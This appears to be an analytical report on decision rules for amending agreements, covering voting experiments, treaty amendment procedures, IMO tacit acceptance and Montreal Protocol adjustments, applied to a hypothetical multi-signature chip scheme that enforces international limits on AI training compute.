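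In one setting, 70 per cent of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour, so a red ball was only weak evidence against blue. In the other, the blue jar was 99 per cent blue and the red jar only 30 per cent red, so a red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar. Even if the other eight students had all seen blue, the odds would still have favoured the red jar by nearly two to one, so a group with even one red ball should have chosen it. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the last 25 rounds.

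| Rule | Red ball is weak evidence | Red ball is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Lowest rate predicted by theory | 9.9% | 6.3% |

Simple majority failed when one member had decisive evidence, and unanimity failed when nobody did. Majority rule with a veto did well in both settings. It did slightly worse than unanimity in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant.

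Under unanimity in the first setting, almost all the mistakes were failures to choose blue. Since the jar was blue half the time, groups missed about three-quarters of the cases in which a change was right. They almost never approved a change when most of the evidence was against it. In an AI agreement, the harm from this bias depends on the proposal. Wrongly refusing A's proposal to raise the compute limit delays some useful research, while refusing C's proposal to lower a limit that new algorithms have made dangerous leaves the danger in place.

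### Objecting without blocking

The companion theory paper, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, explains why the extra option helps. Under unanimity a member can reveal doubts only by killing the proposal. With a separate veto, a member with weak unfavourable evidence can vote no and let the majority decide, while one with decisive evidence or a vital interest at stake can still block. In the example with three states, this raises the share of correct choices from 65 to 74 per cent. (Bouton and colleagues say that unanimity gives the right decision about 88 per cent of the time, but 88 per cent is the ratio of these two figures.)

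Members who share a goal provably never do worse under majority rule with a veto than under unanimity, provided they settle on the better of the rule's two possible equilibria. Members who always prefer the status quo lose nothing, because they can veto under either rule. The rule can also require a number of yes votes other than a simple majority, and for any given quality of evidence, some threshold makes the best use of that evidence.

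The UN Security Council has moved towards a rule that lets permanent members express mild opposition without blocking a resolution. The UN Charter requires nine of 15 votes, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, which would seem to make an abstention by any of them a veto, but the Council has long not treated it as one. Between 1946 and 1997 it adopted 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without the explicit support of all five, and in December 1973 it passed one on which all five abstained.

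A chip that only counts signatures can't apply this rule, because a mild no and a veto both appear as a missing signature. The parties couldn't solve this by sending the chip a signed veto, because the chip's owner could block the message. Each approver could instead sign one of two statements, "approve" or "no objection". The chip would install an update only if all five approvers had signed one of the statements and at least three had signed "approve". An approver would veto by signing neither, so a lost key would block every update, as it would under unanimity.

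Under this rule, B in the invented agreement, which has doubts about C's proposal, could sign "no objection" and let the others decide whether the evidence for a lower limit was strong enough. A would veto the proposal under either rule, because its objection does not depend on that evidence.

The advantage also shrinks if members can share their evidence honestly before voting. Bouton and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv, in which discussion before the vote greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. Even when governments talk, they might not reveal what their intelligence services or leading AI companies know, especially if a rival could use it.

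The wording of the options mattered too. In another version of the Bonn experiment, the rule stayed the same, but the button marked "red" cast a veto and students had to press "abstain" to cast a mild no. When a red ball was weak evidence, the share of students who vetoed after seeing one rose from 2 to 28 per cent. The error rate rose from 12.7 to 36.3 per cent, almost as high as under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues doubt that experienced diplomats would make this mistake, but they might face a similar problem at home if voters or legislators regarded anything short of a veto as consent.

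### Agreeing to be bound

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested whether people would accept enforcement, which none of the games above did. Groups of four could create an institution that punished its members for failing to contribute to a common fund.

Suppose four players have 20 points each, and every point put into a shared fund returns 0.4 points to each of them. A player loses 0.6 points for each point contributed, but the group as a whole gains 0.6. Everyone ends with 20 points if nobody contributes, and with 32 if everyone contributes everything.

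Before deciding what to contribute, the players said whether they were willing to join the institution. The willing players then voted, and the institution came into force only if all of them agreed. It had running costs, and its fines were large enough that members gained nothing by holding back. Players who had stayed out could keep their points and still collect from the fund. In the example, if three players join, each member gets 24 and the outsider gets 44, before running costs.

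By the end of the 20 rounds, between 70 and 100 per cent of groups had an institution, depending on the treatment, and about three-quarters of the institutions included all four players. On standard assumptions about self-interest, the theory predicts an institution just large enough to benefit its members, with everyone else free-riding. But players were reluctant to go ahead when somebody stayed out, even if they would have gained by it. In the example, they would rather have 20 points each than accept 24 while an outsider got 44.

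Unanimity helped in this game because it let each player join only if the others did too. A compute limit could start the same way, with chips enforcing it only after every major AI power had signed. The experiment does not show that later changes to the limit should also require unanimity, because the institution's rules were fixed.

The success did not extend to larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, found that institutions almost never formed when the group grew from four people to eight or twelve. Individuals were less willing to be bound, and those who were willing struggled to reach a unanimous decision. In an April 2025 draft, they also reported that people who had stayed out became more reluctant to change their minds. These findings support Aarne and Petrie's advice to keep the number of approvers small.

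More demanding terms can also discourage people from joining. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested the kind of coalition economists use to model international agreements. Few players joined when members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole.

### From students to governments

The small groups in these experiments resemble the handful of approvers in most chip proposals. The computer carried out every decision, so a student who lost a vote could not ignore the result. In that respect, the experiments are closer to hardware-enforced terms than to ordinary treaties.

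The stakes were far smaller, with students earning about £10 on average in Oxford and €13 in Bonn. Larger stakes would make a wasted round more expensive, but they would also make it worth holding out for a slightly better deal.

The Oxford students also had identical positions, which made an equal split an obvious compromise. States with very different AI industries have no such obvious compromise. The same limit for everyone would constrain A far more than E, while a limit in proportion to each state's present computing power would preserve A's lead. Unanimity would therefore probably cause more delay among governments than it did in Oxford.

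Miller and Vanberg reshuffled their groups between games, as did Bouton and colleagues, so participants could not return favours or build reputations. Governments that revise a ruleset every few months could trade concessions, with one accepting a lower compute limit now in return for a looser rule on research later. That would make unanimity more workable. But a government might also refuse a good offer to show that it will be difficult next time, which would have gained the students in these experiments nothing.

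The students also answered to nobody else, whereas a legislature can limit what its negotiators may accept. Miller and Vanberg expected further delay under unanimity if players could announce demands before bargaining began, as governments routinely do in public.

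## Surveys of amendment clauses across treaties

Researchers have counted how often governments use the amendment rules in their treaties. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 691 environmental agreements with at least three parties, signed between 1857 and 2015, on subjects including fish stocks, air pollution and nuclear testing. Of these, 335 contain amendment rules. Some have one procedure for the main text and another for technical annexes, which brings the total to 491 procedures.

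The other 356 agreements rely on the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Every party must agree to the text of an amendment, unless they vote at an international conference, where two-thirds is enough. The amendment then binds only the states that accept it.

### Four kinds of procedure

Bélanger and Morin sorted amendment procedures by whether one state can block a change and whether a state can stay under the old terms after the others adopt new ones. They left out two procedures with unclear wording.

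| Type | Can one state stop the change for everyone? | Can a state keep the old terms? | Procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Yes | No, but every state has agreed to the new ones | 166 (34%) | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Yes, but only when the parties adopt the text | Yes | 100 (20%) | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | No | Yes | 193 (39%) | 38 | 2.75 |
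| Hard majority | No | No, unless it leaves the treaty | 30 (6%) | 30 | 1.40 |

If a chip requires every approver's signature for an update, any one of them can block a change. Requiring only four of five signatures and making updates compulsory lets a majority impose changes on the minority, which governments have rarely accepted in treaties. Of the 223 treaty amendment procedures that let a majority bring a change into force, 193 allow the minority to stay out of it.

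Even the 30 hard-majority procedures seldom force a new obligation on a state. Under 14 of them, a state that does not accept an amendment automatically leaves the treaty. In the International Tropical Timber Agreement, for example, producing countries and consuming countries each hold 1,000 votes as a group, and an amendment needs a large majority in both groups. Once enough members have ratified it, the rest have 90 days to do so or they cease to be parties. The other 16 procedures could bind a state that neither accepted the change nor left, but most of them deal with minor matters. A few treaties, such as the Abidjan Convention on the coasts of West and Central Africa, let a majority impose important changes, but their parties have never amended them.

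Other surveys add less on this question. In 2006 Bernhard Boockmann and Paul Thurner studied 102 environmental treaties, which they divided into 400 parts by amendment procedure. Bélanger and Morin point out that the study's flexibility score mixes amendment rules with arbitration rules, and that it did not compare treaties with and without amendment procedures. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Random sampling avoids the bias towards famous treaties, but the book concentrates on duration, withdrawal and dispute settlement and seldom mentions amendments.

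### Why the averages can mislead

Governments amended treaties with a soft-majority procedure about three times as often as those with a hard veto. They amended treaties with no amendment procedure an average of 0.10 times. The treaties also differ in other ways, so these figures alone are not enough reason for an AI agreement to copy the soft-majority rule.

Governments that expect to revise a treaty often have good reason to give it an easy amendment procedure, so the need for change may explain both the rule and the number of amendments. Soft-majority treaties also have far more parties, any of which might propose an amendment. 45 per cent of soft-majority procedures apply only to annexes, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Adding one chemical to an annex counts as an amendment, as does rewriting a treaty's governance.

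Treaty age is a less likely explanation, because the median signing date is 1993 or 1994 for all four types. But the formal rule seems to explain only part of the differences between them. Treaties with a soft veto have the fewest amendments of the four types, even though a soft veto should make amendment easier than a hard veto does.

The number of amendments is also a poor guide to how many states each one binds. The Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, began with 12 substances, and its parties later added 20 more. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China 11.

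The survey is more informative about which rules powerful states accept. Hard vetoes are most common in small treaties and in those where one party is much richer than the rest. They are more common where the United States or Russia is a party. China appears more often in soft-majority treaties, partly because it tends to join very large agreements. A chip agreement with a few approvers, including the United States, would resemble the treaties that usually have a hard veto. This fits Aarne and Petrie's prediction that major powers would refuse to be outvoted, but does not show that a veto would serve them well.

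### Silence as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, allows a cleaner comparison because it changed its amendment rule while its subject stayed the same. Its early conventions required about two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it took effect. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea. None gained enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

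The 1974 version of the convention introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. Once the parties have adopted an amendment, it takes effect after a set period, normally two years, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If fewer object, the amendment binds every party that did not object, and the old rule still applies to those that did. IMO amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Bélanger and Morin count 58 amendments to the 1974 convention.

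The old procedure, like a chip that counts signatures, treated a government too busy to reply as if it were opposed. In the invented agreement, C's proposal for a lower compute limit fails on a chip that requires four of five signatures if A refuses and B never answers. Under a tacit rule that required two objections to block a change, the proposal would pass because only A objected. Two parties could still block it, but both would have to object.

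A secretariat with its own key could certify to the chips that the deadline had passed with fewer than two objections. To limit the secretariat's power, the chips could also require signatures from three approvers.

Tacit acceptance disadvantages governments with few diplomats, which may miss the deadline to object and become bound by an amendment they would have opposed. Such a government might notice the mistake in an ordinary treaty when writing the domestic law, but it might learn of a hardware-enforced amendment when a training run stops.

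### The shipping vote that governments put off

In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft net-zero framework for shipping, which combined a standard for cleaner fuel with a price on greenhouse gas emissions. More than 60 countries voted in favour, 16 voted against and 24 abstained, according to Grist. The framework would become part of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, once members formally adopted it at a special session in October.

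Opponents attacked the acceptance procedure as well as the framework at that session. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reported that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance. The drafting group left both options in the text. *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, gives the thresholds. Under tacit acceptance, the framework would take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the tonnage, objected. Under explicit acceptance, two-thirds of the parties, with half the tonnage, would have to notify the IMO of their acceptance. If 55 of 100 parties with equal fleets accepted, 20 objected and 25 did nothing, the framework would take effect under tacit acceptance but not under explicit acceptance.

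The members settled neither question. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. China and India voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained, although they had supported the framework in April, according to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025), from the engine-industry association CIMAC. Adoption under MARPOL requires two-thirds of the parties voting. If the 57 members that voted for the delay had voted against the framework, it would have failed even if every abstaining member had supported it.

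The IMO's ordinary procedures continued to work. At its next regular session, which ended in May 2026, the same committee adopted stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The committee sent the net-zero framework to a working group. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that by the end of November, several delegations were arguing that the relevant part of MARPOL did not allow any mandatory payments.

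The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December and did not reopen the special session. It agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which members will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification.

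The outline is weaker than the 2025 text. It replaces two tiers of emissions targets with a single tier that would split at an unspecified date. Companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund as the original would have required. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) also reports that most parties, by then including China, still backed the original framework.

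Tacit acceptance had helped the IMO after members agreed on a text, but it could not get them to agree on one. It also drew opposition once the stakes rose, because it was designed for changes that governments don't mind and gives opponents less time and fewer ways to stop them. Parties to a chip agreement might likewise accept tacit approval for bug fixes but demand explicit signatures for a new compute limit.

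Dominguez's reason for caution would apply less to chips. Shipping rules depend on governments to write laws and inspect ships, so an outvoted government can do a lot of damage by cooperating badly. Chips would apply a new limit without that government's help, but the other parties would still need it to admit inspectors and perhaps to sign the next extension.

### Opting out of a shared ruleset

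An opt-out leaves two versions of a treaty in force. Bélanger and Morin give the example of a treaty with six members, which form 15 pairs. If one member rejects an amendment, the old terms still govern its relations with the other five, or a third of the pairs. If two reject it, the old terms govern nine of the 15. The five parties in the invented agreement form ten pairs, so opt-outs by A and B would leave seven of them under the old compute limit.

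Chips running identical code could still apply different limits. The ruleset could list a limit for each state, or a chip could adopt a new limit only if the file also carried the signature of the state where the chip was installed. A location check or a key loaded at the factory would have to identify which state's limit applied to each chip. The parties would also need a rule for training runs that used chips in several countries. They could apply the lowest limit of any chip involved, but a company in C could still avoid its government's limit by renting chips only in A.

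The technical problem is probably the easier one. When Australia declines to restrict a chemical, other countries still gain something from restricting it themselves. But C, D and E would gain little from a lower compute limit if A opted out of it, so they would have good reason to reject any amendment that allowed this.

Opting out of a looser limit is simpler. If the others raise the limit to 10²⁷ FLOP, B can hold its own companies to 10²⁶ by domestic law, without any special feature on the chip. But B's law would not restrict the larger models that A may train.

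Shipping treaties use a tonnage condition to keep smaller fleets from being bound by a rule that doesn't apply to most ships. If parties with half the world's fleet object to an amendment, it fails for everyone. An AI agreement could count each party's share of registered AI chips in the same way, but a party with half the chips could then veto any amendment by opting out.

### Consensus with and without a possible vote

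Unlike IMO members, who could have voted in 2026 and chose not to, parties to the UN climate convention cannot vote on most decisions. They were supposed to adopt rules of procedure at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, and the draft included rule 42, an ordinary UN provision for a two-thirds vote when all efforts at consensus had failed. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters objected, on the advice of American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests. In a separate dispute, donor countries insisted on consensus for decisions about money.

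Adopting the rules required consensus, so the objectors could block the rule that would have let others outvote them. The parties have applied the rest of the draft ever since, as if they had adopted it, and consensus remains the default. A three-quarters majority can amend the convention, and in 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using this route to introduce voting, but they never gained enough support. Each government would also have had to ratify the change, which could have left some parties under a voting rule and others outside it.

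Without an agreed definition of consensus, the outcome depends largely on the presiding officer. Six countries prevented the adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009. A year later in Cancún, the conference president overruled Bolivia's objection, and in 2012 another president ignored Russia's request to speak and declared an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol adopted. Russia responded by holding up one of the climate convention's negotiating bodies for an entire session in 2013. A chip would remove this ambiguity, since nobody could declare a missing signature present, but it would also remove the discretion that allowed more than 190 governments to proceed over one objection.

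Several other environmental treaties allow votes but rarely hold them. Parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the Stockholm Convention have made most of their decisions by consensus. Melissa Blue Sky, an environmental lawyer, told Grist that "the only reason consensus works is because there is a threat of a vote." A government that expects to lose a vote has reason to settle for a concession. Depledge describes the same effect on a small scale in the climate talks, where chairs have occasionally threatened to put procedural matters to a vote and holdouts have usually backed down.

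The treaties in this comparison differ in more than their voting rules. Cutting fossil fuel use threatens the main income of several states, while phasing out a few pesticides does not. Governments also adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without a voting rule. Depledge supports introducing one but told Grist that its absence was not the main reason for slow progress. The shipping talks also suggest that other factors matter, because opponents there faced a possible vote and still won a delay and a weaker text.

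Chips could reproduce the threat of a vote by applying an update immediately if all five governments had signed it, but only after 60 days if four had. The delay would leave time to negotiate with the fifth government. The chips would need a trustworthy clock and a record of when the four signed, so that those governments couldn't backdate the file.

### Binding states without their consent

Legal scholars disagree about how far international law should depend on the consent of each state. Andrew Guzman argued in 2011 that the commitment to consent is "a major problem for today's international legal system", because it lets a state that is comfortable with existing rules block changes that would help nearly everyone else.

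Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, makes a more conditional case for binding states without their consent. International rules can fall short because too few states take part or because participants fail to comply. Binding states without their consent addresses the first problem but may aggravate the second. Using examples from counter-terrorism, environmental protection and human rights, Helfer argues that it can reduce both problems when a state's best course is to comply once the rule exists. In other cases, states are still tempted to defect.

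Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, has some sympathy with the case for majority decisions but calls it one-sided because it leaves out arguments about who should decide which questions. Under strict consent, however, states may turn to informal institutions if formal law cannot deliver cooperation. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, note Krisch's concern that this leads towards more hierarchical government. A small state might then have less influence than it would as one voter among many.

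Jutta Brunnée, writing about environmental treaties in 2002, puts less weight on the formal act of consent and argues that much of a rule's authority comes from the process through which states develop and apply it together. Persuasion may therefore still be necessary when chips enforce a rule, since a government that regards the rule as illegitimate may start looking for ways to replace the chips.

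International bodies rarely bind dissenters. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* (Meyer 2014) names the UN Security Council and technical adjustments under the Montreal Protocol as two of the few well-known exceptions. States more often make non-binding decisions instead. Parties to the Ramsar Convention on wetlands used a series of such decisions to shift its emphasis from protecting listed sites to the "wise use" of all wetlands. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a recommended ruleset that operators could install or ignore.

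Meyer also identifies a weakness in ordinary consensus, which is that a state can demand changes to a text as a condition of adopting it and then decline to ratify the result. In 2010, states that favoured weaker rules won concessions on the crime of aggression at the International Criminal Court, although some of them probably never intended to accept the amendments. Chips would remove this weakness if a signature on an update both adopted the rule and put it into force on the signer's own chips, because no government could then weaken a limit for others without being bound by it.

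Defenders of majority voting can reply that no state is bound without consent, because each state agreed to the voting rule when it joined. Krisch describes this as consent "at one remove". On a 4-of-5 chip, which an outvoted state could not easily ignore, that consent would have to cover every ruleset that any four approvers might sign.

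## Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol lets a majority of governments tighten a numerical limit for all of them, which makes it a close diplomatic precedent for a 4-of-5 chip. Governments adopted the treaty in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. It limits each country's production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

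The parties can change the rules in two main ways. An adjustment changes the controls on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and it binds all parties without new ratification. An amendment changes the treaty's text, for example to add a chemical, and binds only the parties that ratify it.

### From an assessment to a binding limit

Article 2(9), whose original wording appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, sets out the procedure for adjustments. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, and the parties must base any adjustment on these assessments. The secretariat must send each proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

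At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus. If they fail, they can as a last resort adopt the proposal by a vote of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, provided it also meets a second condition, which changed in 1990. Under the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, only parties that vote yes or no count as "present and voting" (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 9*). If the phrase means the same in the protocol, a vote of 90 to 40 would meet the two-thirds requirement even if the other 68 parties abstained.

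The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, then notifies the parties. The adjustment binds all of them six months later, unless the decision sets another date. Bélanger and Morin found few other environmental treaties in which a party can be outvoted and cannot opt out. An outvoted party can leave the protocol on a year's notice, but even if it gave notice on the day it was notified of the adjustment, the adjustment would bind it for about six months before its withdrawal took effect.

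The parties last used the procedure at a November 2018 meeting in Quito. They adopted the adjustments on 9 November, the UN sent its notice on 21 December, and the changes took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). The proposal must have gone out by early May 2018, so the process took at least 13 months. If computing needs fall threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a compute limit adopted on the same timetable would be more than three times too loose by the time it took effect.

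### What needs an amendment

Adjustments can change how much of a chemical the parties may produce or consume, and by when. They can also change its ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much ozone it destroys relative to the same mass of a standard CFC. Some adjustments replace a single number. In 1995, for example, the parties tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs and often replaced them. Each developed country's cap included a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that the parties lowered this percentage from 3.1% to 2.8%.

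An adjustment is much like changing a number in the parameter file that Petrie and Aarne propose for chips. But their code would permit only values within a fixed range, while an adjustment can reduce a limit to zero.

The adjustment procedure can also loosen a rule. The 2018 adjustments allowed small remaining quantities of HCFCs for servicing existing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*. They also let the parties approve further essential uses of HCFCs by a simple decision, without another adjustment. The procedure is the same for tightening and loosening, so nobody has to decide which of the two a proposal does overall.

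Adding or removing a chemical requires an amendment, as does changing the voting rule or the treaty's funding. The 1987 text was confusing about how to add a chemical. It required the parties to follow the Vienna Convention's procedure, which includes ratification, but also provided that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of those voting had accepted it. The parties deleted the two-thirds provision in 1990.

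The Vienna Convention requires the same six months' notice and effort at consensus for amendments, with the same two-thirds vote as a last resort. Governments must then ratify the amendment. It normally takes effect once two-thirds of the protocol's parties have ratified it, and applies only among parties that have done so. An amendment can set a lower threshold, and the 1990 amendment required only 20 ratifications.

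At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties used the two procedures together, with an amendment to bring more chemicals under control and an adjustment to tighten the limits on the original CFCs. Two years later in Copenhagen, they used adjustments to bring all the deadlines forward. The table shows when developed countries had to end production and consumption, apart from essential uses and supplies for developing countries. It draws on the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* and the later text in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

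| Chemical | 1987 rule | Deadline set in 1990 | Deadline set in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five CFCs | Cut to half the 1986 level from July 1998 | 2000 | 1996 |
| Ten other CFCs | None | 2000 | 1996 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | None | 2000 | 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | None | 2005 | 1996 |

Only three months after the London Amendment came into force, the Copenhagen meeting used an adjustment to bring the phase-out deadline for methyl chloroform forward by nine years. Making the change by amendment would have let each government decide whether to accept the new date.

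An adjustment can't add a new chemical to the treaty. Companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 global HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The parties had to add HFCs by amendment.

Chip rules could have the same weakness. A limit on training might lead developers to put more computation into running models, which the ruleset might not count. Lowering the training limit would not help, even if it required few signatures. The parties would need new code, and Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for new code than for a changed limit.

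### How long each procedure took

The parties adopted seven sets of adjustments and five amendments between 1990 and 2018. Each row of the table covers one meeting, and the brackets give the time from adoption to entry into force.

| Meeting | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 (8 months) | August 1992 (25 months) | CFC phase-out; more chemicals; a fund for developing countries |
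| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 (10 months) | June 1994 (19 months) | Earlier deadlines; HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide added |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 (8 months) | None | Lower HCFC cap; methyl bromide phase-out |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 (9 months) | November 1999 (26 months) | Faster methyl bromide phase-out; trade licences |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 (8 months) | February 2002 (27 months) | Limits on production for developing countries; one chemical added |
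| Montreal, September 2007 | May 2008 (8 months) | None | Faster HCFC phase-out |
| Kigali, October 2016 | None | January 2019 (27 months) | HFCs added |
| Quito, November 2018 | June 2019 (7 months) | None | HCFC exemptions |

Adjustments took effect after about eight months on average and amendments after about two years. At the four meetings that adopted both, the adjustments took effect between 9 and 19 months sooner.

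The parties chose part of the delay before amendments take effect. The Kigali Amendment received the required 20 ratifications more than a year before it took effect, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), but its text set January 2019 as the earliest date it could do so. The London Amendment took effect seven months after its target date of 1 January 1992 because too few governments had ratified it in time.

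Adjustments and amendments differ more in how many parties they bind than in how soon they take effect. An adjustment applied after eight months to every party already bound by the original controls, while an amendment might apply to only a few dozen parties after two years. By October 2016 the first four amendments had 197 parties each, so the Beijing Amendment took up to 17 years to reach them all. The Kigali Amendment had 176 of 198 parties by 18 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 still outside include Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Algeria and Ukraine.

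Formal procedure accounts for only part of the time it takes to change a treaty. Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, and the parties took seven years to agree. The 2007 campaign to speed up the HCFC phase-out succeeded in about six months. The HCFC change may have been faster partly because the treaty already covered HCFCs, whereas many governments thought HFCs belonged in the climate negotiations.

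The parties adopted five of the seven sets of adjustments between 1990 and 1999 and have adopted only two since. The voting rule stayed the same after the London Amendment took effect, so it cannot explain the decline. By 2000 developed countries had stopped using most of the chemicals concerned, which left less to adjust.

### From consumption to a double majority

In 1987 the second condition for an adjustment was that the parties voting for it account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few large users could therefore block a change. Developing countries used little, so the condition gave them almost no power, although their consumption could later grow enough to offset everyone else's cuts.

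The London Amendment replaced this condition with separate majorities of the developing countries that Article 5 entitles to later deadlines and of the other parties. Decisions about the fund require the same two majorities, and its executive committee has seven members from each group.

The double majority now protects the richer countries more than the developing ones. About 150 of the 198 parties count as developing countries, which leaves about 48 richer ones. If every party votes, a two-thirds majority takes 132 votes. Even if all 48 richer countries vote in favor, the other 84 votes must come from developing countries, which is more than half of them. The two-thirds rule alone gives the richer countries no such guarantee, but under the double majority any 24 of them can block an adjustment that all the other 174 parties support.

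A chip could apply either version. To check for a double majority, it would store each approver's public key and group, then count the signatures from each group. To check a consumption condition, it would need each party's share of registered chips, which somebody would have to keep up to date.

Suppose that A has 45 per cent of the chips in the invented agreement, B has 35 per cent, and C, D and E together have 20 per cent. Under the 1987 rule, C's lower limit would pass without A if B signed, because B, C, D and E make up more than two-thirds of the parties and have 55 per cent of the chips. Under a double majority with A and B as one group and the rest as the other, it would fail, because a majority of a two-member group requires both members. The double majority is meant to protect groups, but with so few members it gives each leading power a veto.

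Parties can also dispute which group a country belongs to. At the 2023 meeting, the United States proposed reclassifying China as a developed country. China asked for the item to be removed from the agenda, and the meeting left it in brackets pending informal talks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023). The classification affects more than voting, since developing countries also have later deadlines and access to the fund. If chips enforced the groups, moving a country between them would require an update, so the parties would need to decide which majority could approve it.

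### The cut that would happen unless stopped

Article 2(4) of the 1987 protocol also required each party to reduce its consumption of the original CFCs to 50 per cent of the 1986 level from July 1998. The cut would take effect without further agreement unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

Under the clause, the limit would tighten unless the parties acted. Cancelling the cut also required a higher threshold than deepening it, because an adjustment needed support from parties representing only half of consumption. A country with just over a third of consumption could by itself block the cancellation of the cut, but not a deeper cut.

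In the invented agreement, the parties could have written the original ruleset so that the limit falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, unless four parties with two-thirds of the chips decide to keep the higher limit. C would then no longer need B's signature to lower the limit. To stop the reduction, A would need B and at least two of the three smaller parties, C, D and E, all of which want the lower limit. A chip could readily enforce such a clause because it consists of a date and two numbers, but the chip would need a trustworthy clock, and the ruleset would have to stay in force until that date.

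A default cut, like Petrie and Aarne's permitted range, lets the parties do some of the bargaining early, but it also specifies what happens if later bargaining fails. The parties can still choose a cut of the wrong size. In 1987 governments thought halving CFC use by the late 1990s was a demanding target, but within three years they had decided to end CFC use. AI developers might likewise find a method that needs a hundredth of the computation, and a scheduled tenfold cut would then be too small.

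The automatic 50 per cent cut in the CFC clause never took effect. The parties replaced the clause in London, and under the deadlines they set in Copenhagen, developed countries stopped using CFCs two and a half years before the cut was due. The clause is therefore a precedent for governments signing such a term, but it provides no evidence of whether they would accept an automatic cut that a powerful state had tried and failed to stop.

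### Whether the parties ever voted

The parties may never have voted on an adjustment. Grist's *UN Climate Talks Are Built on Consensus. That's Part of the Problem* reports that they "didn't vote on anything until 2016", by which time they had adopted six of the seven sets of adjustments. The UN's notice of the seventh set, in 2018, records its adoption but no vote, although a formal notice of this kind might omit one. The parties seem to have continued to prefer consensus. In 2023 they chose the members of the treaty's committees by acclamation, "avoiding a vote", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

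If no vote has ever taken place, no state has had to apply an adjustment it voted against. The protocol shows that nearly every government will join a treaty under which others could outvote it, but not what a major power would do after losing a vote.

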